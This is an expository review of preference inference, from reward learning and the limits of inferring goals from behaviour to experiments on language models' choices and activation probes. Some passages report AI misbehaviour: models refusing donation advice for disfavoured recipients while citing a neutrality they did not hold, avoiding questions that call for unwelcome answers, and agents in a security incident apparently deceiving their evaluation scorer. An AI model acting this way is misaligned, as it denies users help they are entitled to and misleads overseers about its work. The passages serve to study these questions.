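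Jeon and colleagues fit the state of the world into the framework by treating Alice as choosing among possible states of the room. Each state stands for all the pasts that end in it, and its value is their average reward. They note that this gives a slightly different formula from the original, but in the example of the five crossings the difference is large. If Alice doesn't care about the vase, the intact and broken states have the same average reward, so the new formula gives each a probability of one half. The original gave the intact state 1/32, because only one of the 32 possible series of routes spares the vase. If she does care, and values an intact vase 4 more than a broken one, the new formula gives the intact state 98% (with β equal to 1). A robot that finds the vase intact should therefore be only 66% sure that she cares, as if she had crossed the room once.

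The original formula is better here because Alice never chose between an intact vase and a broken one. She chose a route five times, and the vase survived as a result. The state of the room is non-choice evidence, although it tells us about her preferences only through choices she made. Describing that state as a choice doesn't make it the kind of data an experimenter gets from offering tea or coffee, because nobody recorded the options. The formula also assumes that people tend to pick what is better for them. One could describe a rat licking its lips as choosing from a set of possible facial expressions, but it doesn't lick them to get a better outcome.

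Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examine what happens when the observer is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In their simulations with demonstrated routes, the typical mistake made no difference to what the robot did, and some kinds of mistake do no harm on average. In the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of what it should have. They didn't test inference from the state of the world, where the options are the states a person could have reached in the time available. A robot that finds an unmarked carpet would need to know whether anyone could have walked on it, because if the fitters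 laid it that morning, its condition is no evidence of what the family wants.

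## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

To infer what people want from what they do, an observer has to assume something about how their wants lead to their actions. The model of the taxi drivers assumes that they choose well apart from random noise, and the model of Alice and the donuts allows for false beliefs and temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot do without such assumptions and learn people's mistakes from the same behaviour as their preferences, even if the observer knows everything a person would ever do.

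### One policy, many explanations

They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns R into a policy, and it includes all of the person's skills, biases and oversights. If π is the policy, then

p(R) = π

The observer knows π and has to find p and R. This is a bit like finding two numbers from their product. If the product is 12, the numbers could be 3 and 4, 1 and 12, or -3 and -4.

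If a chess player keeps losing and makes the worst available move in every position, at least five explanations fit that behaviour.

| What she wants | How she chooses her moves | Planner and reward |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Badly: she picks the worst move for her goal | p and R |
| To lose | Well: she picks the best move for her goal | -p and -R |
| Nothing | By fixed habits, whatever the reward | Indifferent planner, reward of zero |
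| To make exactly the moves she makes | She takes the move she likes best, without looking ahead | Greedy planner, reward of 1 for her usual move and 0 for any other |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | She takes the move she likes least, without looking ahead | Anti-greedy planner, reward of -1 for her usual move and 0 for any other |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate because each one just restates her policy. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward turns the player who wants to win into the player who wants to lose. Given any reward, the planner -p does what p would do given the negative of that reward, so -p(-R) = p(R) = π.

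Suppose a chess player makes 38 sound moves and two blunders, and loses. The usual explanation is that she wanted to win and made two mistakes. The sign-reversed explanation is that she wanted to lose and made 38 mistakes. Both explanations predict the same move in every position, even though the second sounds absurd.

We could add rows to the table indefinitely, because for any reward there is a planner that yields her policy. The planner can ignore the reward and output her moves. Her moves are therefore consistent with wanting to keep as many pawns as possible, or wanting to finish before lunch.

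Observing an agent in new situations can reduce the ambiguity that remains when she is perfectly rational, as with the diverted roads. It doesn't help here, because π already specifies what she would do and say in every situation. If she groans after a blunder and tells us she wanted to win, the sign-reversed planner produces the same groan and the same words.

### How badly a helper could go wrong

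Suppose a robot is meant to help her but doesn't know whether she wants to win or lose. Helping her get what she wants is worth 1 to her, and helping her get the opposite is worth -1. Regret is the gap between the best result the robot could have achieved and the result it did achieve, so the largest possible regret is 2. If the robot helps her win with probability q, its expected regret is 2(1 - q) if she wants to win and 2q if she wants to lose, and one of these is always at least 1.

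Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the largest possible. The theorem implies that the person's behaviour doesn't rule out that reward, but not that she is likely to have it. The NeurIPS conference accepted the paper in 2018 and made referees' reports public. One referee thought this part added little to Everitt's theorem and considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution.

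### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

Scientists constantly face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. A player who wants to lose and makes 38 mistakes in 40 moves seems like just the kind of explanation that this preference should eliminate. To test the idea, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The argument runs as follows:

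1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit her behaviour can produce her policy by applying one to the other. So a program for the policy need be only slightly longer than a program for any pair that fits.
2. Anyone who has a program for the policy can turn it into a degenerate pair with a few extra lines, such as "ignore the reward and do this".
3. So the degenerate pairs are at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits.

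Suppose the shortest program for her policy has a million bits, and each conversion adds at most 100 bits. Any pair that fits her policy then needs at least 999,900 bits, and the pair with fixed habits, in which she wants nothing, needs at most 1,000,100. So no explanation of her play can be more than 200 bits shorter than that pair.

Reversing the signs takes even less code. Adding two instructions to flip the signs turns a program for p and R into one for -p and -R, and the same two instructions turn it back. Which version is shorter depends on the programming language, not on what she wants.

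These results hold for any language in which basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or flipping a sign, take only short programs. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify. But one could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single 0 and every other pair is enormously long. The lengths of programs in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

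Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They give three arguments. First, an acceptable explanation has to specify the size of every bias. For instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, which explanation is acceptable depends on who is judging, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Third, thousands of years of thinking about rationality have not produced a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences.

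These arguments are weaker than the proofs. They show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but not that it takes a longer program to describe than her policy, which is also complicated. Her moves come from a brain, and the shortest program that produces them may well contain something like a goal and a flawed search for good moves. The reasonable pair could then be as short as any other, and might even be a few bits shorter than the degenerate ones. A NeurIPS referee who read the submitted version also thought its assumption about complexity lacked support, although the authors' reply later persuaded the referee.

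The conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false. If the reasonable pair were the shortest of all, its sign-reversed version would be almost as short. A preference for simplicity might rule out the idea that the player has no goals, but it gives no principled reason to think that she wants to win rather than lose.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much either. Counting running time as well as length makes little difference, because a player with fixed habits needs hardly any more time than her policy does. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows an explanation in which she plays by habit as White and values her moves for their own sake as Black.

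### What people assume about each other

Anyone watching the game would say that she wanted to win and blundered. People make such judgments all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from behaviour alone. These might include that players normally want to win and that a groan after a move means regret. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot imply how they ought to be without some further premise.

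An AI system could adopt the same assumptions, which would mean treating people's shared judgments about mistakes as correct, or at least as the ones to go by. This seems fine for blunders at chess, but people agree less in other cases. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle involving gambles, respondents gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. In a 1984 comparison, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

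Another approach treats apparent biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and memory, in the environment where people evolved. That could supply a planner without asking anyone's opinion. But Armstrong and Mindermann object that it assumes people roughly aim for what evolution selects for, which they don't.

### Learning mistakes from tasks with a known reward

If we already knew what someone wanted in some tasks, we could see what mistakes she made there and correct for them in other tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does this with a neural network. Each training task comes with recordings of behaviour and a list of states labelled with their rewards. One part of the network condenses the recordings into a summary of the task, and another part uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. Because the network learns to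 predict rewards directly from behaviour, it doesn't have to model the planner.

With unlimited data, the method provably approaches the best estimate that the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough, that training finds its best settings, and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

They tested it on a simulated robot arm, with up to 1,280 training tasks, 100 demonstrations of each and 10,000 labelled states per task. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal. An arm trained on the inferred rewards brought the object 82% of the way on average, compared with 90% for an arm trained on the true rewards. Methods that copy the demonstrations made no progress. In a simpler task, some demonstrators reached for the wrong point, which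 in the extreme case was the mirror image of the goal. The network could correct such errors because it had learned in training how the wrong points related to the right ones. In the extreme case, an observer who assumed these demonstrators were competent would have sent the arm in the opposite direction.

The method sometimes failed when the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the arm could go. It then predicted high rewards in the wrong places, and the arm went there. All the demonstrators were computer programs, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with people.

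This reply adds the assumptions that the labels in the training tasks are the person's real rewards and that she makes the same kinds of mistakes in new tasks. A researcher could pay the chess player for every win and label winning as 1. But her behaviour can't prove that she wants the money, so the label already contains a normative assumption, though a mild one that most people would accept. The assumption about new tasks is harder to accept, because researchers know the reward mostly in games and exercises with a set goal, while the man with pneumonia faces a very different kind of decision. Someone who overlooks threats to her queen may not make comparable errors about antibiotics.

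Armstrong and Mindermann mention a method that needs fewer labels. It starts with a planner that is rational apart from noise and adjusts that planner until it fits the behaviour. This makes the sign-reversed player unlikely from the start, but only by assuming that people are close to rational.

### Looking inside the planner

The theorem concerns an observer who sees only behaviour. Two people with the same policy may be thinking different things, which Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a poker player called Alice. She holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, so the better hand will take the money.

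Alice may call because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation. If we could read the program Alice runs, we could tell which reward she has. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

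It would do so only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really measures that chance. If the label is wrong and the quantity stands for her chance of losing, the first program belongs to someone who wants to lose. Brains don't come with labels. We could partly test a label, for example by giving Alice better cards and checking whether the quantity rises, but we would still have to assume that whatever drives the choice is a preference and not a habit or a compulsion. This assumption can matter, since the electrodes made Berridge's rats eat food without making them like it more.

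Armstrong and Mindermann note that, in practice, we could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. If she folds whenever she is sure to win, we would conclude that she wants Bob to have the money. This sensible conclusion assumes that she is reasonably good at getting what she wants.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Some assumption about the planner is unavoidable, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study mathematically how accurate it has to be. They call the assumed planner the "behavioural model". They measure how differently the inferred and true rewards rank all possible policies, on a scale where 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the opposite ranking, and 0.5 means the rankings are almost unrelated.

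If an observer uses the logistic formula and misjudges how noisy someone's choices are, the error changes only the unit of the inferred utilities, so the ranking of the options stays the same.

Even a small error about the discount factor can lead an observer to infer the wrong rewards. Suppose a woman can stay in, which is worth 1, or go out, which is worth 900 tonight but costs her 1,000 tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9, going out is worth 900 - 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so she stays in. With a discount factor of 0.89, it is worth 900 - 890 = 10, so she goes out. An observer who sees her stay in and assumes 0.9 may infer these rewards. If her discount factor is really 0.89, they can't be right, because she would have gone out. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard models, no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true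 rewards. Published estimates of people's discount rates vary a good deal, so some error is likely.

The same holds when the observer is wrong about what the person thinks her actions will do. A man on a dry floor believes it is icy, so he thinks a step to the right is equally likely to take him straight right, up and right, or down and right. Moving straight right is worth -1 to him, and each diagonal move is worth 2. He expects (-1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1 from each step to the right, so he keeps stepping right, but the floor is dry and he gets -1 every time. As in the wax apple example, an observer who assumes that he knows the floor is dry will wrongly conclude that he likes moving straight right. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error about the probabilities can remove the guarantee.

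Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. The logistic formula predicts that you choose tea 50.5% of the time if its utility exceeds coffee's by 0.02, and 49.5% of the time if coffee is ahead by the same amount. A slight miscount can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This matters little when you barely care which you get. Skalse and Abate show that excluding rewards below a certain size to avoid such cases doesn't restore the guarantee, roughly because a reward can contain large numbers that cancel out and leave only a small difference between policies.

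These theorems all describe the worst case, so a single strange reward is enough to break a guarantee. The example of the woman's evening out depends on two huge rewards that almost cancel, which is rare in practice. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the inference to plausible rewards might avoid some of the problem, as long as the true reward is among them. This restriction would be another normative assumption, though a fairly modest one.

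Evidence from simulations is more encouraging than the theorems. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. According to Schwarzer and colleagues' summary of Skalse and Abate's earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an observer who assumes the logistic formula can still work out the best policy if the person takes the best action more often than any other. Occasional blunders therefore do little harm, but a chess player who usually falls into the same trap will appear to prefer falling into it.

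An agent's mistakes can even reveal more about its preferences than rational behaviour would, if the observer knows what kind of mistakes it makes. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of an agent that can approach one of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't show which one it prefers. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which reward it prefers.

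## What language models choose, and what they do when nothing is offered

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what a person would do in every situation. Nobody knows nearly that much about a real person, but a researcher can ask a language model almost any question hundreds of times without it remembering its earlier answers. This makes the model's choices easy to collect. It is harder to infer anything from them about the model's other behavior.

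### Fitting utilities to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected choices from 23 models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times in each order to measure how often the model chose each outcome. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they tested only some of them, starting with a random selection and then concentrating on pairs whose outcomes had come up rarely and had similar estimated utilities.

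To turn the frequencies into utilities, they used a relative of the logistic model that goes back to Thurstone, whose method Mosteller and Nogee had borrowed for their dice game. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility varies from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) - μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

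where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a kayak 0. If both variances are 1, the model picks the parrot about 76% of the time. If both are 0.25, it picks the parrot about 92% of the time. The researchers fitted the averages and variances to some of the answers and used them to predict the rest.

The predictions improved as the models got larger. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. The utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was also closer to the average utility of its prizes in larger models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. This was well above chance, but these questions were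 also hypothetical.

The findings that attracted most attention concern exchange rates between lives. For each country, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives there:

u(N) = a · ln(N) + b

Suppose the utility of N lives in a country is a ln(N) + b, where a is 1 for both the United States and Japan, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Ten American lives then have the same utility as one Japanese life, because ln(10) is about 2.3. "Utility Engineering" reported roughly this rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But the rate depends on a as much as on the gap in b. If a were 0.2 for both countries, a gap of only 0.46 would give the same rate. A model whose utilities barely depend on the number of lives can therefore produce an alarming exchange rate from a slight preference between countries.

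### Wording, order and a neutral answer

When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" regardless of which was option A. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how GPT-4o expresses indifference when it has to pick something. They support this by showing that utilities fit many models' answers better when the two orders are averaged. However, GPT-4o would give the same answers if it had a habit of picking "A" that only a fairly strong preference could override. It might then slightly favour the car over $3,000, and averaging would still record indifference.

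To test whether the wording mattered, they also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options "Red" and "Blue", and placed the questions within long records of software work. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed highly correlated across these changes. So the rankings don't depend on one phrasing, but in every variation the model still had to pick one of two outcomes.

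Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, let GPT-4o say that it was indifferent. It then valued lives from different countries equally, though it had ranked the countries when it was required to choose. They also gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Listing the answers in reverse order, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

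The neutral answer has two possible explanations. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny favouring one country's people when asked outright, so GPT-4o may have learned to say that all lives are equal while its forced choices show otherwise. Or it may be close to indifferent, and its forced choices show only how it breaks ties. People also break ties consistently, for example by taking the snack on the left. A consistent way of breaking ties can help predict the next forced choice, but it would be odd to call it an exchange rate between lives.

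Changing the details of a story can also change the answer. In *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), a GPT model put looks first when choosing a partner for a man, but financial success first when the researchers replaced the man with a woman. This could reflect a stereotype about what women want rather than an inconsistency in what the model favours. The model was only saying what someone in a story should do, although *Alignment Revisited* calls such choices revealed preferences.

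### Models that have to do what they pick

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object to the label for that reason. In their own experiments, 20 models from ten companies had to do the task they picked, writing their choice on the first line of the reply and then starting work. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose certain tasks, and take no position on whether the models experience anything.

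In the first experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, for example converting 20 temperatures to Celsius or converting 40. Three of the six kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words), and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms). For the same length of output, most models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, which a preference for writing less would not by itself explain. This difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a standard index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that don't, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance.

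Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion and find it surprising, since companies want models that will do dull work. Another explanation is that the tedious tasks, unlike the creative ones, have right answers. The models had to sort up to 160 words without showing any working, and a model trained to be accurate might take the shorter list because mistakes are less likely. Matching the tasks for length doesn't rule this out.

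In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues gave each model pairs of questions, mostly from Quora, and asked it to answer the one it preferred. The models liked troubleshooting and explaining concepts, and all 20 tended to avoid ethical judgments and requests for recommendations. The paper reports the results as Elo scores, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen. The most and least popular kinds of question were usually over 600 points apart, so a model would pick the more popular one about 97% of the time.

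They then related the choices to 15 features of the questions, which the models themselves had labelled. A high chance that an honest answer would be unwelcome lowered a question's score by 310 points, and obscenity lowered it by 463. They call the first result covert sycophancy, because the models avoid questions that call for bad news rather than flattering the people who ask them. The result depends on labels that the models often disagreed about. It also shows only that a model takes the other question when there is one, not that it would answer dishonestly if it had no alternative.

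The third experiment used tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic work assignments from 44 occupations. The models ranked professional, scientific and technical work highest, and real estate, retail and finance lowest. They agreed less about sectors of the economy than about kinds of question. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for sectors and 0.79 for kinds of question.

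The order of the options also strongly influenced many of the models. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two work assignments by 257 to 1. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second of two questions by about 5 to 1, but the first of two work assignments by about 3 to 1. This reversal makes it less plausible that each model has a fixed letter it picks when it has no preference. Order had much less effect, on average, on models that reason before answering.

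Wang and colleagues remove this bias from the scores by adding a constant to the utility of whichever option comes first. The correction works well for a small bias, but if a model nearly always takes the first option, few choices are left for estimating anything else. The bias also affects their finding that more capable models are more consistent. On the work assignments, the trend was no longer significant once they left out the models with a strong bias. They prefer the figures that include every model, because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. Those figures are a fair description of the choices, but they can't show that more capable models have more coherent preferences about work.

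Economists make people live with their choices to give them a reason to choose what they really want. A hungry person who falsely says she likes nuts will have to eat nuts. The same argument may not apply to models, since these experiments are partly meant to find out whether a model loses anything by converting 80 temperatures. The design is still useful because it records what models do when they are free to pick their own work, and some users will give them that freedom.

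### Free time

Wang and colleagues also tested the models without offering options. They told each one to write about anything it wanted, in any form, and collected 20 pieces from each. A language model labelled 336 of the 400 pieces as contemplative. The most common themes were memory and attention, and others included silence, stillness and imperfection. The models rarely wrote anything instructive, although people mostly use them to explain things.

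In a second version, the researchers told the models they had some free time and gave them a terminal and web access for up to ten turns. The models differed more than in the first version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, GPT-5.4 read astronomy news, and some of the weaker models got confused by the tools and stopped early.

Wang and colleagues used the written pieces to make 20 questions for the second experiment. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a piece and asked it to write a question that could have prompted the piece, in the casual style of a real person on Quora. An essay on the hidden complexity of fungi, for instance, became a lower-case question about what makes fungi so special. The researchers added these "leisure" questions to the 180 real ones, and nearly every model preferred them to every other kind, often by hundreds of points.

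So what the models wrote when they had no options predicted what they would pick when they had some. The two kinds of evidence came from separate conversations, and the free writing can't contain a bias towards the first option because it offered no options. If the preference for these questions came only from the choice format, they would be unlikely to match the free writing.

The agreement doesn't show that the models enjoy these subjects, or even that they chose the questions for their subjects. A language model wrote all 20 leisure questions and people wrote the others, so the models may favour questions phrased by a model. The leisure questions also tend to be abstract and harmless, qualities the models favoured in real questions too. A useful control would have the same model write questions from encyclopaedia articles or repair manuals. If those scored equally high, the leisure questions'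 high scores would be unrelated to the free writing.

Even with that control, the result could have a simpler cause. Training makes some kinds of text more likely than others, and a model that readily produces reflective essays might pick questions that let it produce one. This would be a real disposition and would help predict what the model does, but the model wouldn't have to be ranking outcomes. The results also don't show that each model prefers questions based on its own writing to questions based on another model's, which would be better evidence of individual tastes. And although the models could write about anything, they were still told to write, and the same models did quite different things when they had a terminal.

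### Offering a model what it prefers

A model might work harder to bring about an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues did, separately for religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, most of the preferences were sensible, such as saving elephants over cockroaches. But the models also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims well above Christians.

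The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without being told which outcome each was written for.

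Excluding ties, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Pieces written for a preferred outcome also did no better than pieces written for no outcome, so the explanation can't simply be that the models found both outcomes worth working for.

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the models were already doing their best and whether the judges could tell good work from bad. They kept the outcome the same and added a passage to one version of the prompt urging the model to do well. The judges preferred the work from the urged version 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, winning 61.2% of the time. Urging made the essays, summaries and reports longer and their vocabulary rarer, and the judges may have preferred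 them for that alone. But the judges also preferred the urged translations, which were more fluent, so the models clearly had room to do better work.

Urging is a somewhat different test, however, because it directly tells the model to write better, and models are trained to follow instructions. To respond to the sponsor's offer, a model has to connect the outcome with the quality of its work and act on that unprompted. It might also doubt that the sponsor exists. But another result suggests that the models didn't just ignore the offer. When winning would fund something harmful, their work was worse than when there was no sponsor, and won only 40.5% of the time, even after the researchers removed outright refusals.

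So the models' work responded to a consequence, but not to the consequences they had ranked in the choice test. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers probably train models to avoid, so a trained reluctance to help with harm could explain the result without a general tendency to promote whatever ranks highly. The models are a little like Berridge's rats without dopamine, which licked their lips at sugar but wouldn't go and get it. But the rats' expressions were evidence of liking that didn't depend on choice, whereas the only evidence for the models is the ranking from the choice test.

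By contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that in a task that led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive it. However, a model might persist for longer without writing any better.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Some preferences do carry over to other behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, studied five models and 72 possible recipients of donations. They measured the models' preferences by having them choose between every pair of recipients, and by asking them to rank half the recipients. The two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. They then looked at what the models did for a user in separate conversations.

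| What the model did | Relation to its preferences |
|---|---|
| Advised a user which of two recipients to donate to | Very strong in all five models (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) |
| Divided $100,000 among recipients | Strong in all five (0.80 to 0.91) |
| Refused to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred recipients in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answered reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly more accurate for preferred recipients in two models, signs of the opposite in one, no clear effect in two |
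| Did longer tasks with tools to benefit a recipient | No effect found |

The first result is less impressive than it looks from the numbers, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The researchers also told the model in the prompt that the decision was subjective, which may have led it to use its own ranking. Still, the user wanted advice and hadn't asked what the model liked.

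The refusals are more telling, because nobody had offered refusing as an option. The reasons models gave for refusing also varied with their preferences. When three of the models refused to compare recipients they liked, they nearly always said the choice was personal to the user. For recipients they disliked, they gave that reason only 51 to 61% of the time, and often said they had to remain neutral. A user who saw only one refusal couldn't tell that the recipient had affected it.

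The largest effect on the reading questions was tiny, with one model answering 89.5% correctly for its favourite recipients and 88.9% for its least favourite. The longer tasks involved only ten recipients for each model, and Slama and colleagues warn that they could have missed a small effect there.

They suggest two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences whenever a user needs a task done, or the preferences may be only associations learned from text, strong enough to affect how a model orders a list but too weak to affect anything else. The difference matters for safety because suppressed preferences could return in a model with less of that training, or when it isn't clear what would be helpful. Repeating the experiment at different stages of training would help distinguish the two explanations.

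### How far the preferences reach

The choice format clearly produces some of these results. The exchange rates between countries are the weakest result, because they disappear when the model can say it is indifferent and can be large even when the underlying preference is slight. But the format doesn't explain why models refuse more often to discuss recipients they ranked low in a different conversation. It also doesn't explain why the ranking of questions matched the free writing, unless the models liked the phrasing rather than the content.

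Zhou and Ackerman found that their models made very orderly choices but no extra effort to win money for the groups they preferred to save. A person who cared ten times as much about saving one group of people as another would probably make some extra effort. So it would also be a mistake to conclude that the models have general goals, which a person would pursue by any available means.

The evidence best fits preferences that hold in one kind of situation but not in others. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from tests designed to measure them with preferences estimated from how models played strategic games. In the tests, the models seemed to care a good deal about their partner's payoff and the environment. Both concerns were weaker in the games, and the concern for the environment was much weaker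 in every model. A single utility function fitted to the tests would therefore predict kinder play than the models showed in the games.

So far, a model's preference rankings seem to affect what it does when its task is to judge something, such as giving advice, picking a question or deciding whether to answer at all. They have much less effect on how well it does a task it has already accepted. This pattern comes from only a few experiments, and the results on harmful causes and persistence don't fit it neatly.

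Researchers face the same uncertainty when they have only a record of what happened. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what a group of the company's AI agents had been doing in a security incident that July. Greenblatt (2026) infers in a summary that much of the agents' effort went into deceiving the program that scored their evaluation. Such a record can't show whether the agents would have the same aim in other situations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models again in similar situations and search their training data.

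The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that if a company lets a model pick jobs from a queue, the real-estate work will pile up. They don't show whether the model will do that work badly when it is the only job left.

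## Reading preferences from a language model's internal activity

Anyone who can run a language model on their own computers can record its calculations while it reads, before it has chosen or written anything. A model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for that token. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, each list has 5,376 numbers. The model combines information from earlier tokens, so the list for the last token of a request can reflect the whole request.

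A linear probe turns such a list into a score by multiplying each activation by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 2 and -1 and a constant of zero. A request for a limerick that produces activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would score 2 × 1.5 - 0.5 = 2.5, and a request for a tax table that produces 0.2 and 1 would score 2 × 0.2 - 1 = -0.6. Researchers find the weights by fitting the scores to utilities they have already estimated for a set of tasks. They call the list of weights a direction, because adding a positive multiple of it to the activations raises the score.

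### Scoring one task at a time

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to the activations of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths problems and harmful requests. Each model repeatedly chose which of two tasks to do, and they fitted utilities to these choices as Mazeika and colleagues had. They then gave each model one task at a time and recorded its activations at the end of the request. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to tune it and 1,000 to test it.

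On the unseen tasks, the scores correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers trained the probe without a whole topic, such as coding, and then tested it on that topic, the correlations were 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen.

A probe could do this well without detecting a preference. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) points out that a model that merely recognises the word "rejected" could produce the same signal as one that represents the outcome as bad. If Gemma nearly always avoids harmful requests, a probe that detects harm will also predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore fitted a second probe to the same utilities, using the representations of a text encoder, a model that represents the content of a text but doesn't choose between tasks. This probe was less accurate than the first for both models, and the gap was larger on unseen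 topics. The models' activations therefore seem to contain information about their preferences that a description of the task lacks. But the encoder is a much smaller model, so part of the gap may arise because it represents the tasks in less detail.

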